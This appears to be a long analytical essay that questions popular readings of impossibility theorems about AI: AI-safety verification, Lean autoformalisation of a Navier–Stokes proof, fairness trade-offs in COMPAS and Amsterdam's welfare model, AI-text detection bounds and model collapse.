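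The first step relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney that doesn't support it. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, like a cloth pressed flat. These curves and points leave most of the plane untouched, so they aren't dense.

The third step confuses what a class of networks can do with what each network in it does. A network with all its weights set to zero gives the same output for every input and has no catastrophes. Yao replies in effect that useful networks are different, because researchers can find adversarial examples (tiny changes to an input that make a network err) for nearly all of them. These examples show a real weakness in existing networks, but they can't prove a theorem about every possible network.

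The fourth step is an assumption. Lean can check a proof about a neural network by applying fixed logical rules, without approximating anything.

In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". Yao describes safety-critical engineering as depending on a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and AI as a technology for situations where nobody can write such a list. The conclusion follows from these descriptions alone, so the argument works only if both are accurate.

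The same preprint argues that machine learning can't produce safe systems because teaching a rule requires comprehensive examples, which nobody can supply without already knowing the whole rule. But the purpose of machine learning is to learn from incomplete examples. By the same argument, no network could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list every possible picture of one.

Yao adds that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, and warns in the preprint's plain-language summary that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Like the running-time limits on agents, this warning concerns the worst case and depends on an unproved conjecture. coNP-completeness is also a weaker obstacle than undecidability, because a method that always works exists, even if it is sometimes far too slow.

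### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that an initially smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company released a paper in mathematical prose and a version in Lean, which took GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours to write and verify. Other mathematicians working on related problems also relied on Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster had held back one result because Lean hadn't finished verifying it.

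A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argued that the Lean proof doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. The paper distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate mathematics into a formal language. In the first, the AI is given a correct formal statement of a theorem and has to produce any proof of it that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning.

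They illustrate the difference with a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the expression equals 1. When they asked a ChatGPT model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid formal proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

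Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work. In one lemma (an intermediate result), the prose version controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the prose proof and that the prose needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the prose proof is wrong.

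The theorem is still proved. A Lean proof doesn't have to follow the prose, as long as each step is valid and the final statement is the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows "that the theorem is correct".

People do need to check the final statement. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta's paper reported that the project had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A Lean user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code even though it stated different mathematics from the book. A single theorem is much easier to inspect than a library of 45,000 declarations.

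### Why faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the second task, the faithful translation of arbitrary text. In their example, a textbook contains an equation with several whole-number unknowns and an adjustable number n. The textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

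The remark is elementary algebra if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N, and r is undefined. A careless translation into Lean can hide this, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Then r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

A faithful translator would have to find out whether N exists. For equations with at least nine unknowns, this is as hard as determining whether a program runs forever on at least one of its inputs. No program can do that in every case, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. More complicated definitions produce harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty. This is the precise meaning of the informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

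The theorem covers a translator that must respond to every possible text with either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. A translator that could also answer "I can't tell whether this number exists" would avoid the theorem, just as a compiler avoids Rice's theorem by rejecting some good programs. The translator could also state the assumption explicitly by writing "if N exists, then …", which isn't quite what the textbook states but wouldn't mislead anyone.

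In their abstract, Bastounis and colleagues present the Navier–Stokes mismatches as showing the effect of this theorem. The mismatches have a simpler cause, which they describe later in the paper. When any proof that Lean accepts counts as success, nothing forces the AI to follow the prose. Comparing m + 4 with m + 5 doesn't require solving an undecidable problem, and GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in under four minutes when they asked it to look for mistranslations in the lemma.

 

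Some commentary on the paper confused the two tasks. Hetzscholdt (2026) published one example, *A new study reveals that AI can produce computer-verified mathematical proofs*, on 9 October 2026 with the byline "by ChatGPT-6". Its headline includes the phrase "a dangerous illusion of certainty", and a second title begins "When AI proves the wrong thing". The commentary compares the problem to a translator changing a contract for 100 products into one for 90. That comparison fits a mistranslated theorem, because the error changes what the contract is for. But in the Navier–Stokes case, the differences that Bastounis and colleagues found are in the intermediate steps, and the AI proved the right theorem by another route. The commentary later concedes that a formal proof is valuable evidence for the statement encoded in Lean.

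Some of the earlier coverage made the opposite mistake and overstated what a Lean proof establishes. The Next Web wrote that a Lean proof "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". This is true of the theorem but not of everything in the prose paper. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof to learn whether smooth flows can break down, but anyone who wants to use the m + 4 lemma in other work has to check the prose argument for it, because the Lean version that Bastounis and colleagues examined proves only the weaker result.

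## Does the fairness theorem show that fair algorithms are impossible?

The theorem rules out exact equality between groups on several measures at once, but only when the predicted event is more common in one group and the predictions are imperfect. It doesn't determine which measure defines fairness, and the differences it requires can be small. Officials can calculate these differences from figures that many agencies already collect.

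### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk".

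| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of the second and third rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row and replied that the label meant about the same for both groups.

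*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in processing the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the predictive values in the table are probably too high. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's complaint.

### What the theorems prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions for scores that are probabilities. The first is calibration within each group, which means, for example, that in each group about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The second is that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same condition for people who do. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions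 are perfect.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who reoffend, and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y = 0 and x = 1. Everyone who reoffends then scores 100%, and everyone else scores zero. The argument does not depend on how anyone produced the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies equally to human judgement.

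Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, deals with yes-or-no labels. She shows that the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate p always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula only relates counts of people. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

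| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All the people it flags, if 70% of flags are right | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

A court could equalize the false positive rates by randomly ignoring four out of every seven flags in group A. The group's PPV would stay at 70% and its false positive rate would fall to 13%, but the tool would miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Under the theorem, some measure must differ between the groups, but people can choose which one.

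If the base rates are equal, the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate. If the PPV is 1, the false positive rate is zero for both groups. The second exception covers slightly more than perfect prediction, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly can still miss some reoffenders.

### How large is the conflict?

The formula also shows how the gap changes as the groups become more alike or the tool improves.

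| Base rates | PPV | FNR | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% and 12.9% | 17.1 points |
| 50% and 40% | 70% | 30% | 30% and 20% | 10 points |
| 50% and 45% | 70% | 30% | 30% and 24.5% | 5.5 points |
| 50% and 50% | 70% | 30% | 30% and 30% | 0 |
| 50% and 30% | 90% | 10% | 10% and 4.3% | 5.7 points |
| 50% and 30% | 99% | 1% | 1% and 0.4% | 0.6 points |

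The formula accounts for much of the disparity in COMPAS but not all of it. Across all defendants, the PPV was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. A tool with those same figures for both groups would have false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That 16-point gap is smaller than the 21-point gap ProPublica found, and there would be no gap in false negative rates. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could build such a tool from the information COMPAS uses.

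### "Mathematically inevitable"

ProPublica reported on the theorems under the headline *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. "Bias" here means unequal error rates, which are inevitable only if the designer insists on equal predictive value. The same article describes how Chouldechova avoided them by reinterpreting the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The labels' predictive value was then 69% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the gap in predictive value grew from about 4 points to 10. People can disagree about whether equal error rates are worth the larger gap.

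Lawyers on either side could use the result. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (January 2017) presented the research as support for challenging COMPAS as racially biased. Northpointe had already used similar reasoning to defend itself, calling the disparity "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently (quoted in Green, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, 2021). The theorem shows that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe while the base rates differed, but a court would still need an argument about fairness to decide which of them was right.

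RAND's *Algorithms Teach Us Why Equity Is Hard* (2022), a commentary that the Los Angeles Times (2022) also ran, says that no algorithm can attain both types of fairness, and that trying is "as hopeless as pinning down both sides of a seesaw". It then mentions that predispositions to some cancers may differ between racial groups, as if this made a hard problem worse. But in the theorem, such a difference creates the problem, and the two types of fairness are compatible when a disease is equally common in both groups.

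In the newsletter article *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, davidhoze goes further and says mathematicians proved that fairness in algorithmic systems is "impossible to achieve". Researchers share some responsibility for this wording. A 2017 research note is titled *The impossibility of "fairness"*, although it puts "fairness" in quotation marks and states both conditions. Chouldechova was more careful, writing in her introduction that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

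### How often is near-equality possible?

Few officials need error rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues asked what happens if fairness measures are allowed to differ slightly between groups.

In the case above, with base rates of 50% and 40%, the false positive rates were 30% and 20%. Suppose the PPV is now 72.5% for the first group and 67.5% for the second, and the FNR is 32.5% for the first and 27.5% for the second. The false positive rates become about 26% and 23%, so the groups differ by no more than five points on any of the three measures. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same PPVs and FNRs give false positive rates of about 26% and 15%, which are still 11 points apart.

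For a version of the problem that uses overall accuracy in place of PPV, Bell and colleagues derive a formula. If γ is the permitted margin and ε the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the margin is

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

With a margin of five points, this is 75% when the base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by 10. With a margin of one point and a 20-point difference, it is 19%. These figures cover every possible pair of error rates, including those of useless tools, so they aren't the probability that a real tool will be fair.

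Error rates within a few percentage points of each other can also differ by a large ratio, and ProPublica's original complaint was about a ratio. False positive rates of 6% and 2% are within five points of each other, but innocent people in one group are three times as likely to be flagged.

Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they searched for a group of people to select, as a school might select pupils for tutoring, with about 30% of the choices wrong and all three measures (FPR, FNR and PPV) nearly equal. They found one for 29 of the combinations, though sometimes only for selections of a certain size.

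| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected when near-equality was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the US, women and men | 44% and 49% | Any |
| Travel time in the US, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |

The level of the base rates matters as well as the difference between them. A gap of 21 points was manageable for travel times, where the rates were fairly close to 50%, but a gap of 18 points was too large for the German exam, where the rates were low.

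The search chose whom to select using everyone's actual outcome, information no real tool has when it makes a prediction. The 29 successes therefore show that near-equality is rarely mathematically impossible, but not that a model could identify those people in advance. Bell and colleagues leave open how to build a model that does. Concluding that fair models are available nine times out of ten would be another overreading.

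### Green's objection

Green accepts the proof but thinks it addresses too narrow a problem. The theorem covers only how to label people, taking the base rates and the consequences of a high score as given. A perfect predictor would satisfy every fairness measure in the COMPAS dispute. But if judges detained everyone it flagged, they would still jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants before trial, because of a difference in reoffending rates that Green attributes to past and present discrimination.

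He proposes two kinds of reform. One reduces the difference in base rates, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. The other reduces the harm that follows from a high score, for example by offering support instead of detention. He reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending.

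In terms of Chouldechova's formula, the first reform brings the values of p closer together, which reduces the conflict. The second leaves the error rates unequal but makes a false positive less harmful. Green calls these reforms an escape from the impossibility. The formula would still hold after them, but its consequences would be less serious.

Other researchers consider the trade-off unavoidable. Green quotes Richard Berk and colleagues, who write that it "has real bite" and that "total fairness cannot be achieved". He also cites Kleinberg and others, who argue that algorithms can help because they force people to state and quantify such trade-offs. Green replies that concentrating on the trade-off makes detention look like the only response to risk.

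Both positions seem right, but about different decisions. A judge at a bail hearing has to work with current base rates, since better schools can't change them in time for the hearing. A legislature deciding whether to adopt a risk score has more options, and it should consider Green's question first.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's officials faced both decisions when they developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. They wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained figures for the original model.

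| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, much as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, shown in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row because it thought that measure put too much weight on efficiency.

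This choice could leave non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones did warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the chance of a wrongful flag for someone whose papers were in order would be 37% for a non-Dutch applicant and 28% for a Dutch one.

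To reduce the disparity, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not warranted investigation. The gap in the false positive share almost vanished, but the gap in the last row grew. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse relative to them.

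Lighthouse Reports describes such a result as "mathematically guaranteed" and compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The theorem shows only that the gaps between groups in PPV and in false positive rate can't both be zero. A poor tool can still narrow both gaps at once. Suppose that in the earlier example the tool's PPV had been 60% for group A and 70% for group B, with false positive rates of 47% and 13%. Raising group A's PPV to 70% would close the PPV gap and halve the gap in false positive rates. The theorem also doesn't imply that a change made for one nationality must harm parents.

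In the summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on live applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being much better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city shelved the project that November.

The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because Amsterdam had chosen a single measure, and no theorem prevents a model from being equal on one measure. Abandoning the model wouldn't remove the trade-off either, since the theorem also covers human decisions. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

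In March 2022 the city's Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection was close to Green's, and no choice of fairness measure would have resolved it. The city went ahead with the experiment anyway.

### Why this theorem has been more useful

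Chouldechova's formula has been more useful for policy than the hallucination theorems where people have put numbers into it. An agency can count everything in the formula for its own tool and applicants, then work out how much equalizing one measure across groups would make another differ. The diagonal proof contains nothing to measure, and estimating δ in the statistical lower bound requires a model's training text and probabilities, which a court or city council rarely has.

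Knowing the size of a trade-off doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. After ProPublica's findings and the papers that followed, officials in Broward County said they had not changed how they used COMPAS scores.

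## Is AI text undetectable, and must models trained on AI text collapse?

The theorems behind these claims don't prove that AI text is undetectable or that models trained on it must collapse. One theorem limits how well any detector can work when AI and human text are nearly alike, but in recent tests the two differed greatly, and the best detectors flagged almost no human writing by mistake. The other shows that models deteriorate without limit when each generation trains only on the previous one's output, but developers don't build their training sets that way.

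### A ceiling on every detector

An AI text detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to call a text AI-written. (It judges who wrote a text, whereas the hallucination detectors discussed earlier judge whether a model's statements are true.) Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

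AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the share of AI writing that falls in the set and the share of human writing that does. TV is 0 if AI and humans produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no texts in common.

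The proof uses the definition of TV, by which the share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts therefore catches a share of AI texts no greater than 1% plus TV. Plotting this limit for every false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) and measuring the area under the line gives the formula.

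If TV is 0.1, the AUROC ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. If TV is 0.9, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. But AUROC can overstate a detector's usefulness when false accusations matter. With a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.875, but a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI texts.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, however large the TV between them, so it applies equally to telling recipes from tax returns. The claim that detection is getting harder also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and give two pieces of evidence for it. In a toy experiment, larger neural networks came closer to an artificial source of three-token sequences. In a comparison of human web text with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from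 2019, the larger versions came closer to the human text. To make the second comparison feasible, the researchers merged the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can only lower the measured TV, so sources that look close in this comparison may be far apart when the full vocabulary is used.

GPT-2 is also a base model, whereas assistants are post-trained for goals other than imitating text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that current assistants have recognisable styles. Given a single story, news article or opinion piece by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time. If texts from two companies are that easy to tell apart, they can't both be close to human text.

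### More text makes detection easier

TV depends on how much text the detector receives. Suppose that 60% of an AI system's posts and 50% of people's posts contain a dash, and that they differ in no other way. For a single post, TV is 0.1, and no detector does much better than chance. But with 100 independent posts per account, a detector that flags accounts with dashes in at least 56 posts catches about 82% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags about 14% of the human ones. With 1,000 posts and a threshold of 551, it misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand accounts of either kind.

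In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proved the general version in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. Unless AI and human text have identical distributions, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for detection grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

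They treat the upper bound as the best detector's score, but the best detector can score lower. In the dash example, its AUROC for one post is 0.55, not 0.595. Their conclusion still holds because the best detector's AUROC is always at least 1/2 + TV/2, and this lower bound rises to 1 along with the upper bound.

The reply is easy to overread too. Chakraborty and colleagues write that detection "will always be possible by collecting more samples". That may be true of their main example, a social media account with thousands of posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. The paper's best possible detector also compares a text's exact probability under the human and AI distributions, and nobody knows those probabilities.

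### "Virtually impossible"

*Decoding the AI Pen*, a 2024 survey, calls the bound "a discovery of impossibility", then explains that it restricts detectors when TV is very small. University guidance makes similar claims but omits the condition. Memorial University's *Issues with GenAI Detection* tells staff that it is "virtually impossible to reliably distinguish" AI output from human writing, because AI tools draw on the text they were trained on. The University of Illinois's *The Problem with Detecting AI Writing* calls detection "problematic and nearly impossible".

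Memorial's reasoning resembles the assumption that TV shrinks towards zero, and both overlook that a system can learn from human writing and still write in a detectably different way. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* relies on experiments instead, and claims that studies have "universally found" detectors too inaccurate for cases of academic misconduct. That may be true of the early studies, but newer ones contradict "universally".

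### What recent tests found

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. On medium and long passages, Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. Its lowest AUROC for any model and genre was 0.9979, on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. If that figure holds beyond the sample, the theorem implies that TV for these short reviews is at least about 0.935.

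They also tested an open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output, and it often did no better than chance. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the economists' own institute, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Someone who had tried only this kind of tool could reasonably have concluded that detection doesn't work.

Later tests gave similar results for commercial detectors. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 500-word passages. Desai and colleagues used a much larger collection and also asked general-purpose models to act as detectors, with a simple prompt and no tools. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic articles from 2013 to 2015 and new abstracts that a model wrote from the same articles.

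| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Wholly AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 306 | 2.6% |
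| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 15.7% |

One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram's maker. Zero false positives among 9,687 texts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, a million essays would still produce a few hundred false accusations. Epoch AI's figures for missed texts come from plain requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of AI text that was harder to recognise.

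Other detectors do worse on human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test of two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when few people had access to capable language models. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. That expected number implies that at least one detector wrongly flagged 5.5% or more of the pages. Requiring both to agree cut the false positive rate to 0.3%.

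Much of the remaining disagreement about detectors is over what counts as AI text. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though they concede that their instructions went beyond correcting grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. Whether these are false accusations depends on whether the rules allow AI editing. Pangram also flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. This isn't a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of those abstracts were written with AI.

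"Mixed" verdicts cause the same difficulty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but a much higher false positive rate for Pangram when "mixed" verdicts count as AI use.

The theorem may matter in practice for text that AI has edited. In one of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2% of the words. If such edits leave no characteristic trace, TV between the edited and unedited texts is small and no detector can separate them reliably. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a smaller sample, recognised only 81% of the human texts that AI had rewritten or polished, compared with 96.5% of the texts that AI had written entirely.

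### Training on the last model's output

AI text also matters to developers, because they collect training data from a web that contains more and more of it. In the abstract of their Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that the "indiscriminate use" of AI output as training data permanently damages the models trained on it. This deterioration is called model collapse.

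A rare subject can disappear by chance when models train on other models' output. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and that a model trains on 1,000 randomly chosen documents and then reproduces what it has seen. There is a 37% chance that none of the documents mentions the disease. If none does, a second model that trains only on the first one's output can't learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

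The loss is permanent only if later models are never trained on the original documents. Early studies of collapse, including a 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues, assumed that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption highly unrealistic, since "the entire internet is not deleted" whenever a company finishes training a model.

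Some coverage left out the word "indiscriminate". Gizmodo reported that models trained on AI-generated data "can recursively destroy themselves", although it also quoted Shumailov's description, which includes the condition. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 Scientific American article saying that AI-generated text becomes "poisonous" to a model "even in small quantities". Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* was more careful, explaining that collapse doesn't mean AI systems would simply stop working.

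### Ten generations, with and without the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much the assumption matters in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model trains on real data. It then labels a new batch of the same size, with fresh noise, for the second model to learn from, and so on. Let c be the first model's error, measured as its average squared distance from the true relationship. Earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the error after n generations is

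c × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the batches accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. The noise in each new batch matters less and less because the batch is a smaller part of the whole. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the last column, each generation's data still replace the previous set, but the second model gets twice as much synthetic data as the first had real data, the third gets three times as much, and so on.

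| Generation | Data replaced | Data accumulate | Data replaced by ever larger synthetic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | about 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | about 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | about 5.2 |
| Limit | none | 1.64 | none |

The tenth models in the last two columns have equally large training sets. Keeping the old data therefore helps beyond adding more data, even though real data make up only a tenth of the accumulated set by then.

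Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on simple children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment. In models that generated faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and the later faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

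The formula also assumes that every generation adds the same amount of data. If each generation of AI output is larger than the last, the original data's share of the total shrinks faster. Developers also usually train on only some of the available data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appears to stabilise in that case too, but that nobody had proved it.

### Has a model collapsed if it gets 55% worse?

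Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they examined. The accumulating models in the table have collapsed if any increase in error qualifies, but not if error has to grow without limit.

Researchers have disagreed about a single graph for this reason. In one experiment with image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents one. Schaeffer and a *Position* co-author also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they had already taken a side, but their account of the definitions doesn't depend on which side is right.

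Definitions can also change within a paper. The 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues defines collapse as a model first losing rare cases and later blending distinct groups together. It then proves that error grows without limit when one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this error grows because the curve's centre drifts away from the true average, not because the curve narrows and loses its extremes, although it does both.

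They also calculate how long a simple version of the replacement process would take to reach total collapse, in which a model can produce only one output. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to the amount of training data, and would be in the trillions for a data set the size of the public web. But rare cases can vanish much sooner. The disease in the example above had a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

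### The case for still expecting harm

Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect rare cases to be lost, although they don't know how many or how quickly. They note that the harm often falls disproportionately on particular groups. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that average error is a poor guide, because a developer trains one sequence of models, not the average of many. In one of its experiments, the last model's diversity disappears with probability one.

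Another worry is that synthetic data could stop models from improving. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt the gains from further training data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but holds that even 1% real data changes this result. Both can be true, because a model whose error stops falling hasn't collapsed in the sense of getting worse without limit. A halt would still be a serious problem for a company paying for ever larger training runs.

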